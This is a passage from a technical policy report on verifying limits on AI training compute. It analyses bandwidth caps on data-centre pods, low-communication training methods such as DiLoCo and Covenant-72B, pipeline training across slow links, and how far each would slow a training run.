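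The card improves security only if the prover cannot reprogram it or send data around it. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, part of its documentation for GB300 systems, lists one BlueField-3 in each four-chip tray for stored files and ordinary network traffic, and four other cards for the back-end network. A limiter on the BlueField-3 would therefore not restrict the back-end network. It would fit well with Plan A's proposal to remove that network, since the remaining front-end traffic would pass through the BlueField-3. The trays in a rack also share the much faster links between chips, so the rack would still work as one pod.

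In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a BlueField-3 card fingerprinted traffic at about 20 GB/s, too slow for a 50 GB/s link. Amodo's engineers concluded that the card was unsuitable and that a server processor could keep up with packets of realistic size. That conclusion applies to links at full speed. Even Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s is only 1/160 of the card's hashing speed, so one card might be able to both enforce the cap and keep a record for replay.

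A verifier that does not trust any part of the prover's server needs its own device on the cable. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes isolating the prover's chips so that all their traffic passes through the verifier's equipment, without either side having to trust the other's hardware. Cankaya recommends keeping such devices simple enough for people to inspect and housing them in enclosures that would reveal tampering. These designs give much better assurance than software but are at an earlier stage. Lucid Computing has not yet built its limiter and plans to let testers attack a first version at a partner's site.

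A device on a declared cable cannot measure traffic on an undeclared one. Cankaya considers a cable's physical position better evidence of its purpose than the labels on the data it carries. Several taps along a path would also help reveal data taking an unexpected route.

Even a modest hidden link, such as a 100 MB/s wireless connection, could carry 100 times as much as a 1 MB/s cap allows and reduce the slowdown by about the same factor. But a large run needs many pods, and each would need its own hidden link. If half of a site's 140 racks contained one, inspectors who opened ten racks at random and could recognise the equipment would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding none. Finding a hidden link is much harder if only a few racks have one, although those racks could do far less training together.

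## How little communication pretraining can manage with

Even the loosest proposed cap on bandwidth between chips would make ordinary pretraining roughly 1,000 times slower, but low-communication training sends far less data, so the cap would slow it less. The right cap depends on how little data such training can send and how much worse the resulting models are.

### How DiLoCo works

Most low-communication training builds on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). The name is short for distributed low-communication training, and the method works in rounds:

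1. Every replica starts the round with the same weights.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for a set number of ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is the pseudo-gradient, which records the replica's total progress over the round and is as long as an ordinary gradient.
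4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. An outer update applies the average to the weights from the start of the round. Every replica takes the new weights and begins the next round.

If θ is the shared weights at the start of a round, θₘ is the weights of replica m after its inner steps, and there are M replicas, steps 3 to 5 amount to

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

θ(new) = OuterUpdate(θ, Δ)

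The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the replicas' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly and got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into each new one.

A replica can be spread over many chips that exchange activations and gradients at full speed during the inner steps, because DiLoCo only changes what passes between replicas. It suits a site with fast links between chips in the same pod and slow links between pods, which is what an interconnect limit produces.

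### How much traffic it needs

The average traffic that each replica sends is

traffic = (N × b) / (c × H × t)

where N is the number of weights, b is the bytes per value before compression, c is the compression factor, H is the number of steps between exchanges and t is the time per step. For DeepSeek-R1 with two-byte values, no compression, an exchange at every step and ten-second steps, this gives the 134 GB/s of the earlier comparison. Exchanging every 500 steps reduces it to 268 MB/s, and compressing the values tenfold as well would bring it down to 27 MB/s.

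The traffic divided by the speed of the capped link is the ratio of a replica's sending time to its computing time. If the replica stops training while it sends, the slowdown factor is 1 plus this ratio. If it can keep training while it sends, the slowdown factor is the ratio if that is above 1, and otherwise there is no slowdown.

Only the time between exchanges, H × t, matters. Faster chips shorten each step, so a bandwidth cap slows a more powerful pod more if the model and the amount of text per step stay the same.

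### The experiments so far

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues trained eight replicas of models with up to 400 million weights and synchronised them every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. For a model with 150 million weights, DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training, which used the same amount of data and computation but 500 times as much communication. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

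Adding replicas helped much less. A run with 64 replicas used eight times as much computation as a run with eight but reached almost the same perplexity, 14.96. A capped data centre could have hundreds of pods, so the small gain from adding replicas matters as much as the long gaps between exchanges.

The original method still sends the whole pseudo-gradient at once, and training stops until the exchange finishes. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues had the replicas synchronise a few layers at a time and continue training while the data was in transit. They also cut each value to four bits. They trained a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens and compared it with an ordinary data-parallel run, which exchanged 4,418 TB. The streaming run exchanged 11 TB, 400 times less. The two models had the same final error, and their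 scores on three standard tests were within about two points of each other.

Douillard and colleagues also estimated that either run would take 6.75 hours on a link of unlimited speed. Over a 125 MB/s link, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours, about 160 times as long, and the streaming run would take 8.75 hours, about 1.3 times as long. But these runs had only two replicas, and the largest model had 4 billion weights.

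A later re-test suggests that the method is fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce one of the changes, training during transfers, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. When transfers lasted five steps, the longest overlap that Douillard and colleagues recommend, training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The re-test left out layer-by-layer synchronisation, which seems to keep the method stable. Overlap also saved almost no time on very slow links.

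In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how DiLoCo's loss of quality changes with model size. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, synchronising every 30 steps, and compared the final error with that of data-parallel training. With eight replicas, the error was 3.9% higher for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. With two replicas, DiLoCo did slightly better than data-parallel training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion weights.

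Even these small percentages matter, because error falls very slowly as models grow. In the formula Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, error is proportional to N to the power −0.0953. The amount of training text grows in proportion to N, so computation grows with the square of N. An error 1.1% higher is therefore equivalent to losing about a fifth of the computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same results that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. Naively extending that trend to 10,000 replicas suggests that a developer would need six times as much computation as in a centralised run.

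Charles and colleagues also simulated training larger models. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and steps of 20 seconds, data-parallel training needs a link of about 40 GB/s to keep the chips computing half the time. With an exchange every 300 steps, 0.21 GB/s is enough. The formula above gives 0.22 GB/s for the same case.

Small companies did the first training runs over the internet at useful scale. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, used up to 14 groups of eight H100s. The groups computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes synchronising.

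Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did much better with *Covenant-72B*, a model with 72.7 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 chips, synchronised every 30 steps. In every block of 4,096 values, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This replaced 131,072 bits with 896, a compression factor of 146. Each participant kept the part it had not sent and added it to its next update, so most small changes were eventually sent.

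Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the link limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and about 110 for uploads, but the transfers would take much longer than 70 seconds at those speeds. Uploading the compressed update of about 2 GB would take more than two minutes, and downloading the other 19 updates would take about ten. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second instead. If so, the links were eight times faster than stated, and the run is weaker evidence that pretraining can work over very slow links.

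The finished model is about as good as centrally trained models of similar size from earlier years. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for LLM360's K2, which has 65 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2 and 82.9% for K2. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, and the three models used different data and training recipes. Nobody has trained the same model on the same data in one cluster, so the quality lost to the slow links is unknown.

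The most recent work focuses more on reliability than bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, lets each replica train at its own pace. A central program collects whatever pieces of the model are ready and sends back merged ones, so a broken chip holds up only its own replica. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, chips did useful work 88% of the time with this method, compared with 58% for data-parallel training. With eight replicas and up to 9 billion weights, models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

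Each replica in Google's design sends 1/24 of the model at every step. For a trillion weights at two bytes each and ten-second steps, that would be about 8 GB/s, far above any proposed cap. The design still matters to a verifier because it gives large companies a commercial reason to develop low-communication training. If they adopt such methods, an honest frontier run could communicate at well below the 134 GB/s in the earlier comparison, and the methods would be much better tested by the time anyone tried to use them under a cap.

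### The distance from frontier runs

Rahman puts the computation used for Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³ operations. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than xAI's Grok 4, the largest frontier run it knew of. Covenant-72B falls in the same range as those internet runs, and newer frontier models have probably widened the gap. Covenant-72B also averaged about 17 replicas per round, whereas a capped hall of 10,000 chips would have about 140 racks.

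Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts the growth can last. The largest active network it found had about a 300th of the effective computing power of a leading data centre. Epoch AI was more optimistic about bandwidth, because developers have several ways of reducing traffic that they have not yet combined.

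This is reassuring about volunteers and small companies but not about the owner of a capped site, who already has the chips. The owner lacks evidence that the method works with hundreds of replicas and a frontier-sized model, but a company or government could gather some of it openly by testing the method on ordinary clusters before an agreement took effect.

### Distant sites joined by fast fibre

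Developers with enough money can also buy faster links instead of reducing communication. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a training run that would use 10 GW across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre would join the sites in a ring. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion weights by ordinary data parallelism, exchanging full gradients at every step.

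Each training step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. This requires 750 TB/s between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Light travels the whole length of the fibre in 24 milliseconds, so distance adds little delay. At worst, the network would lengthen training by 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they outgrow the local power supply, because a split run is harder to manage and needs permits in many places.

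Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two sites 1,000 km apart.

A verifier therefore can't assume that chips in different cities are working on different models. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan would hold about 1,530 racks, so a single 750 TB/s link provides about 490 GB/s per rack. Even Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s per rack is almost 4,000 times lower. Such a run could not operate under any of the proposed caps, and dedicated fibre on that scale would be hard to miss.

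### A trillion-weight model behind a cap

Covenant's settings give a rough idea of how a bandwidth cap would affect a larger model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each rack holds one replica. An update is 4 TB at four bytes per value, or about 27 GB after 146-fold compression. If the rack takes 30 ten-second steps between updates, it sends 27 GB for every 300 seconds of computing, an average of 91 MB/s. Ordinary training, which sends two-byte gradients after every step, would need 200 GB/s, about 2,200 times as much.

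| Cap per rack | Time to send one update | Sending time divided by 300 s of computing | Same ratio for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 3.7 minutes | 0.7 | 1,600 |
| 10 MB/s | 46 minutes | 9 | 20,000 |
| 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | 91 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 MB/s | 3.2 days | 910 | 2,000,000 |

If training stops during each transfer, the slowdown factors are about 1.7, 10, 92 and 910. The highest cap would do little to hinder this kind of run, while the 10 MB/s cap would leave the owner with about a tenth of its capacity. Scher and Thiergart aimed for a factor of 100, which in this example requires a cap slightly below 1 MB/s. They had assumed that low-communication training could cut traffic by a factor of 10,000, nearly five times the reduction Covenant achieved.

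The calculation assumes that a rack can hold the whole replica and complete a step in ten seconds. It also assumes that compression designed for 72.7 billion weights works equally well for a trillion, that the owner uses the full allowance all the time, and that receiving data doesn't count against it.

Receiving updates would probably be limited too, because most proposed caps apply in both directions. Covenant's participants each downloaded every other participant's update. With 20 racks, that would be about 520 GB per round, which takes more than 14 hours at 10 MB/s and would slow training by a factor of about 180. If something outside the racks averaged the updates, each rack would need to download only the average, which would take as long as sending an update if both could be compressed equally well. But the average is harder to compress, because each rack chooses a different set of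 values to send.

Using many replicas also wastes computation. If every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computation needed by 1.5, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, a run on 140 racks needs about 2.6 times as much computation as a centralised run. The 10 MB/s cap would then slow it by a factor of about 26 instead of 10. Charles and colleagues found that this waste shrinks as models get bigger, so 2.6 may be too high for a model with a trillion weights.

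The owner might be able to reduce the bandwidth needed by exchanging updates less often. The 2023 experiments worked well with 500 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as in Covenant. At that interval, the 10 MB/s cap would barely slow the run, and the 1 MB/s cap would slow it only by a factor of about 6. Nobody has shown that a model of this size can be trained with both heavy compression and such long gaps, but a cap based on Covenant's figures would still need a wide margin.

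How much slowdown is enough also depends on how long a developer is willing to wait. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run that makes sense:

T = 1 / (rate of hardware progress + rate of software progress + growth in spending)

At today's pace of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months would finish after one that started later with better chips, better methods or a bigger budget. Rahman estimates that this limit would rise to 740 days under a treaty that slowed progress sharply. A two-month run slowed tenfold would take 20 months, which is within the 740 days, but the same run slowed 92-fold would take 15 years.

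### Rahman's estimates of what slow links cost

Rahman's simulator is the most detailed attempt to turn these experiments into costs. It covers undeclared sites of just under 16 H100-equivalents that communicate over ordinary internet connections, usually at 12.5 MB/s. It estimates how much of their computation contributes to the model:

useful operations = operations performed × η

η = η(H) × η(comp) × η(rep) × η(act)

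- η(H) is the loss from long gaps between exchanges. It equals 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α falls as models get bigger. For a model with 250 billion weights α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges wastes about 9% of the computation.
- η(comp) is the loss from compression. Rahman assumes 150-fold compression at a cost of 1%, based on Covenant.
- η(rep) is the loss from averaging replicas that have drifted apart. It is usually the largest loss, and leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation useful.
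- η(act) applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and pass compressed activations between them.

A further adjustment accounts for memory limits. Small sites can hold only a fairly small model, so a developer with a lot of computation has to train it on far more text than is ideal. The adjusted figure is the computation a well-designed run in one cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

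| Useful operations | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Equally good run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first threshold is therefore cheap to pass and the last one extremely expensive. The 10²⁶ run costs 124 times as much as the 10²⁵ run, but its model is only as good as one from a centralised run about three times larger than the 10²⁵ run. The last column is somewhat reassuring for a regulator worried about the finished model's capabilities, but not for one who must enforce a legal limit.

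In Parshall's modified version of the simulator, used for the power-grid estimates, 10²⁶ operations required only 131 sites. At full speed, that many sites would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the lower number seems to include operations wasted when replicas drift apart. Whether those should count depends on how the law defines its threshold.

Rahman also varied the speed of the links for a run of 10²⁵ useful operations.

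| Link speed per site | Sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 37.5 MB/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 12.5 MB/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 3.75 MB/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 1.25 MB/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Reducing the connection speed from 125 to 12.5 MB/s raises the cost by a factor of less than 2.5, but a further reduction to 1.25 MB/s raises it by a factor of about 90. At 1.25 MB/s, the cheapest arrangement is for each pair of sites to share one copy of the model, and each site does only about 1% of the computation it would do at 12.5 MB/s. Latency makes no significant difference, because each update takes far longer to send than a signal takes to cross the network.

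These results depend on a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, then applied them to models up to 300 times larger and runs with up to 250 times more replicas. The estimates are least certain when a model is split across sites. More cautious assumptions about the loss from compressing activations across eight sites cut the estimated quality-adjusted computation of a 2,000-site run by about half.

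Some of the assumptions favour the developer. Rahman assumes that it has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs, that it is willing to train for up to two years, and that no site is ever late with an update. But the methods keep improving. Rahman raised the compression rate, a central assumption of the simulator, from 16-fold to 150-fold after the results of a single published run, Covenant.

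The steep rise at the bottom of the table is also uncertain, because it depends on the simulator's penalty for replicas that train alone for a long time. In the 2023 experiments, intervals of up to 1,000 steps between synchronisations caused only mild losses, although the models were very small. The true cost at 1.25 MB/s could therefore be well below $2.79 billion.

### Exempting slow links and capping them

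Rahman's figures count against any rule that exempts chips because their links are slow. The MIRI draft treaty and the 2023 US executive order both set their link-speed thresholds at several gigabytes per second. In the simulator, a developer with links of 12.5 MB/s pays only about three times as much for a run of 10²⁵ operations as it would in a single cluster. To make evasion very expensive, the exemption would have to cover only links of a few megabytes per second or less, which is slower than ordinary home broadband.

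The same figures support a strict cap on declared pods, because an inspector knows where those links are and can hold them well below the speeds in Rahman's table. A rack is also much faster than the small sites in the simulator. A Vera Rubin rack can perform about 18 times as many two-byte operations per second as 16 H100s, so it would finish its inner steps sooner and need about 18 times as much bandwidth to train the same model at full speed. The difference in bandwidth shrinks if the developer uses the rack's extra memory and speed to train a larger model, because longer steps leave more time to send each update.

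A cap of 1 MB/s or less would also slow a busy inference service. If the verifier set the cap at 10 MB/s and used replay to keep hidden data to 1% of the traffic, the slowdown in the trillion-weight example would rise from a factor of 10 to about 900. Replay would also have to cover traffic entering the rack, since a training run has to receive the averaged updates.

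## Whether the model fits behind the cap

The trillion-weight example in the previous section assumed that one rack could hold a full replica. If the model is too big for one pod, a replica's chips have to exchange activations over the capped link at every step. Limiting the memory in each pod can therefore hinder a run that a bandwidth cap alone would hardly slow.

### Memory for serving and for training

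Serving a model takes about one byte of pod memory per weight, plus room for KV caches. Training usually takes 16 bytes per weight: four each for a precise copy of the weight and two running averages of its past gradients, and two each for a working copy and the gradient. Lucid Computing estimates that shorter number formats could reduce this to about 8.

Its reference pod is a 72-chip NVIDIA GB200 rack with 13.5 TB of fast memory on the chips. A model with 6 trillion weights, the company's guess at the current frontier, takes up 6 TB and leaves about 7 TB for KV caches. But the same rack can hold the training state for a model with only 0.8 to 1.7 trillion weights. These limits depend on the pod's size and what counts as its memory.

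| Pod | Memory | Largest model it can train at 16 bytes per weight | At 8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack, memory on the AI chips | 13.5 TB | 0.8 trillion weights | 1.7 trillion |
| GB200 rack, including the ordinary processors' memory | 30.5 TB | 1.9 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Vera Rubin rack, memory on the AI chips | 20.7 TB | 1.3 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| 1,000 chips with as much memory each as in a GB200 rack | 188 TB | 12 trillion | 23 trillion |

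The pod in the last row is about as large as the one Google sells for serving. An owner with pods that large could keep a replica of a model much larger than today's frontier models behind a single cap, so a rule based on memory must also limit pod size.

A shortage of memory can lead a developer to train a smaller model on more text than is ideal. In Rahman's simulator, the cheapest run of 10²⁶ useful operations on small unregistered sites trains a model of only 180 billion weights on 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size.

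### A pod sized for serving

Lucid Computing's 2026 design, called traffic shaping, uses memory as a second barrier. Each pod gets only enough memory and storage to serve the largest permitted model efficiently. The 125 MB/s cap applies at the pod's edge, and requests can reach the pod only through the random router, because pods cannot contact each other directly. The aim is to make it impractical to pretrain a model about ten times larger than current frontier models.

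The router would also affect honest operators, because a user's next message will usually reach a different pod. Lucid Computing says the effect on performance needs more research, especially when the service is busy. One possible remedy is to let an overloaded pod signal the router to skip it for about ten seconds.

### Pipelines across slow links

A developer whose model doesn't fit in one pod could split its layers into groups, called stages, and train it as a pipeline with one stage in each pod. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do pipeline training on unreliable machines with slow connections. Several machines hold copies of each stage. For every small batch of text, the software chooses a machine that holds the next stage, favouring those that have been quickest, and sends it the activations. If a machine fails, the software sends the batch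 to another machine with the same stage.

One experiment used 400 cheap cloud chips for about four weeks to train a model with 1 billion weights. Each weight was reused 16 times, so training took as much computation as it would for a model with 13 billion. The model's error fell about as fast as in an ordinary run on 128 better chips.

Pipelines suit large models because widening the layers increases computation faster than traffic between chips. In a test with links of 62.5 MB/s, Ryabinin and colleagues kept chips busy 18% of the time with a small model and 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, reduced the 82% to 60%.

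A random router undermines this method. SWARM chooses machines partly at random, but only among those that hold the right stage, whereas Lucid Computing's router chooses at random among all the pods. If a model is split into 16 stages, only about one delivery in 16 reaches a pod that can use it, and the other 15 use up the allowance of the pods that receive them. The difficulty is in delivering data, not collecting it, because a pod's answers go back to whoever sent the request.

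### The bound on the slowdown

Lucid Computing works out the slowdown for a model with 60 trillion weights. At 8 bytes each, its training state takes up 480 TB, which fills 16 pods if the owner uses all 30.5 TB of memory in each. The formula is

I ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Slowdown factor | The result |
| τ₀ | Tokens per second each pod could train on without a cap | 12,000 |
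| S | Number of stages | 16 |
| b | Bytes per token sent between two stages | 32,768 |
| f | Share of pods that can use a given delivery | 30.5/480, or about 1/16 |
| β | Cap on traffic into each pod | 125 MB/s |

τ₀ is based on the assumption that the rack runs at 40% of its peak speed in one-byte arithmetic, or 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The model is a mixture of experts that uses about 4 trillion of its weights and 2.4 × 10¹³ operations for each token.

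Each token's activations cross 15 boundaries going forward, and their gradients cross the same 15 going back. Each crossing carries 32,768 bytes, for a total of just under 1 MB per token. Because only about one delivery in 16 is useful, the pods must receive about 15.5 MB for every token. At 125 MB/s, each pod can handle about 8 tokens per second instead of 12,000, so the run takes about 1,500 times as long. Compressing the activations fourfold reduces the factor to about 370. Both results match the published figures. If the owner could use only the 13.5 TB on the chips, the model would need 36 pods and the factors would be about 7,800 and 1,960.

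Ordinary training would be even slower. Each pod would need more than seven hours per step to exchange complete gradients through the cap, compared with nine seconds of computing, and misdirected deliveries would add to that time.

With a 370-fold slowdown, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 10,000 racks, or 720,000 chips, about four years. Lucid Computing values that chip time at $50 billion to $100 billion.

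The formula leaves out the exchanges between replicas. The appendix puts them at about 2 MB per token and describes this as negligible, although the activations come to only 1 MB. With the batch size the appendix uses elsewhere, the correct figure is about 0.15 MB, which is small enough to ignore unless the activations are heavily compressed. The claim that no way of packaging the data can avoid the overhead of random delivery rests on a heuristic argument, not a proof.

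### What weakens the bound

A cap ten times higher would reduce the factor of 370 to 37. The slowdown also depends on who assigns pods to routers. Lucid Computing envisions putting each group of at least 100 pods behind its own router. If the operator could fill a group with pods holding the same stage, every delivery would be useful, and the factor would fall to about 90, or about 25 with fourfold compression. Doing this for all 16 stages would take about 1,600 racks. The company considers such grouping the most important weakness and wants an auditor to assign pods at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, the operator would have to move up to 30 TB into each pod to restore its arrangement, which would take 30 to 70 hours at the capped speed. Weekly reshuffles would therefore take up between a fifth and two-fifths of its time.

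Hidden memory reduces the number of stages and raises the share of pods that hold each one, so doubling the memory in each pod would cut a cheater's slowdown by a factor of more than four. Inspectors would therefore have to check disks as well as network equipment.

### How far activations can be compressed

Compression is the weakest assumption. Lucid Computing bases its figure of fourfold compression on experiments that adjusted existing models of up to 1.5 billion weights, and treats eightfold compression in large-scale pretraining as speculative. Other researchers had already reported far higher compression rates on small models.

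In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) restricted a model's layers so that the receiving machine could rebuild each activation from a list of numbers about 1% as long. They reported no loss of quality, and trained a model with 8 billion weights split across four regions. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) uses the same method to let several small machines hold one replica between them, so each participant no longer needs room for the whole model, as it does in DiLoCo.

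Ramasinghe's company, Pluralis Research, then tried the approach in public. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 machines were mostly consumer hardware on home internet connections, and they could join or leave at any time. Volunteers held the middle five of the model's seven stages, while the company ran the first and last on fast cloud machines. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s.

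Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models will need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the work in each stage. The largest model they tested is about 7,000 times smaller than the one in Lucid Computing's example.

Longer tests suggest that the compression does reduce quality. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at 100-fold and 128-fold compression, and every one did worse than uncompressed training. On models with 2 and 3.5 billion weights, split into at least eight stages, the subspace method's error was 0.40 to 0.45 higher than without compression, and the gap seemed to be growing. With the paper's own method, which compresses only at the boundaries between stages, the gap settled at 0.24 to 0.30. Aboudib, Brady and colleagues work for another company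 that develops decentralised training, so they had a reason to find fault with the subspace method, but no reason to exaggerate how much quality their own method loses.

That is a large increase in error. If the uncompressed model's error were about 3, which is plausible for models this small, the compressed model's would be about 9% higher. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, making up the difference would take about six times as much computation. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be the same for much larger models or for pipelines with 16 stages.

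The table below applies the formula to different model sizes. Each model has the same layer width and uses the same share of its weights per token as the model in Lucid Computing's example. The last column assumes hundredfold compression of activations. Exchanges between replicas are no longer negligible at that level of compression, so the column also includes them, using Covenant-72B's compression and its interval of 30 steps.

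| Weights | Pods per replica | No compression | Fourfold | Hundredfold, with exchanges between replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 trillion | 16 | 1,500 | 370 | 36 |
| 30 trillion | 8 | 690 | 170 | 17 |
| 12 trillion | 4 | 300 | 74 | 7 |
| 6 trillion | 2 | 99 | 25 | 3 |

The last column doesn't account for any loss of quality from compression. If hundredfold compression also required six times as much computation, the slowdown for the largest model would be about 200-fold, and 10,000 racks would need more than two years for the run of 10²⁷ operations. If compression required no extra computation, they would need about five months. Smaller models usually have narrower layers, so the lower rows may overstate the slowdown.

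The verifier could recover much of the lost margin by lowering the cap. At 10 MB/s, every figure in the table would be 12.5 times higher, raising the 36 to about 440. Text traffic would still fit, so only pods that handle many images would need the higher cap.

### Models that fit in one pod

None of these slowdowns apply to a model that can train within a single pod, and such a model can still be large. By the common rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, a training run of 10²⁶ operations suits a dense model with about 0.9 trillion weights. Its training state would take up 7 to 15 TB, which fits in a GB200 rack, with some of it in CPU memory if necessary.

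Lucid Computing says that its bounds don't cover models of this kind, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning within one pod, and would leave them to a later system based on replay. It says the router and the cap would still prevent such runs from using many pods efficiently. That looks too optimistic, because every pod in a DiLoCo run holds the whole model. Any pod can therefore use the averaged update, so the random router does little to hinder the run. By the previous section's estimate, a cap of 125 MB/s would slow a trillion-weight run by a factor of only about 1.7, if the averaged update could be compressed as well as the individual ones.

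At Lucid Computing's assumed speed, 140 racks could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 29 days. The cap and the computation wasted by averaging 140 replicas would lengthen the run to about four months. The design could therefore impede training of a model ten times larger than today's frontier models while barely hindering runs at the SB 53 threshold. A 10 MB/s cap would lengthen the same 10²⁶-operation run to about two years.

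The plain cap also does not prevent training that fits inside a single cluster, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list among its drawbacks. Their prototype had no random router and did not limit memory, so it provides little evidence of how well Lucid Computing's additions would work.

### Who produced the estimate, and who would test it

The design was untested when Lucid Computing published it, and the bound comes from the same AI-drafted appendix as the cap. The arithmetic is correct except for the figure for exchanges between replicas. The choice of a fourfold compression limit matters more, and it did not account for results that were already public.

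The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, since its business is verification. *Lucid Computing*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the company's work on confirming which model ran on which hardware and on certificates that prove where chips are.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes an independent test in which the company would build verification equipment and a government-funded institute would try to break it. The institute would write its test plan without showing it to the company and publish the results even if they were negative. Its attackers would try to fake power readings and smuggle data through the network, and the equipment would have to detect traffic above the approved limits. No results have appeared yet.

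## Whether the training that matters still needs fast links

The proposed caps target pretraining, but companies also improve their models with methods that require much less communication between pods. The most important is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a pretrained model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Developers can also update only a small part of a model, train one model on another's output, or run many small experiments. If most progress came from these methods, a cap could stop large pretraining runs and still do little to slow a company's progress.

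### How companies divide their computing

Companies rarely disclose how they use their chips, but the available figures suggest that the final training runs of released models use a small share of their computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a long, expensive process of exploration. Their employer, Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this paid for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. Financial documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares in January 2026 suggest a similar pattern.

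Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and, separately, about $2.7 billion on inference to serve users. Budgets have also grown quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a tenth of that would match its whole research computing budget for 2024.

A cap would still affect more than the final runs, because some experiments are also large training runs spread over many pods. Spending is also a poor guide to where a model's abilities come from, since an expensive experiment may lead nowhere and a fairly cheap round of RL may add a lot.

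### What moves between chips in RL

In pretraining, every forward pass comes with a backward pass. In RL, the model writes each attempt one token at a time, with a forward pass for each token, but needs only one backward pass for the whole attempt. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says the ratio of forward to backward passes can easily reach 1,000 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference in computing, because a pass for one token takes much less computing than a pass over a whole attempt. In the best-documented run over the internet, INTELLECT-2, generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights, or a little over 80% of the total.

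Developers often use one group of chips, the trainer, to update the weights and another to generate attempts with ordinary inference software. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two flows of data between the groups, with attempts and their scores going to the trainer and new weights coming back. The chips that generate attempts don't need to exchange data with each other, just as in normal inference.

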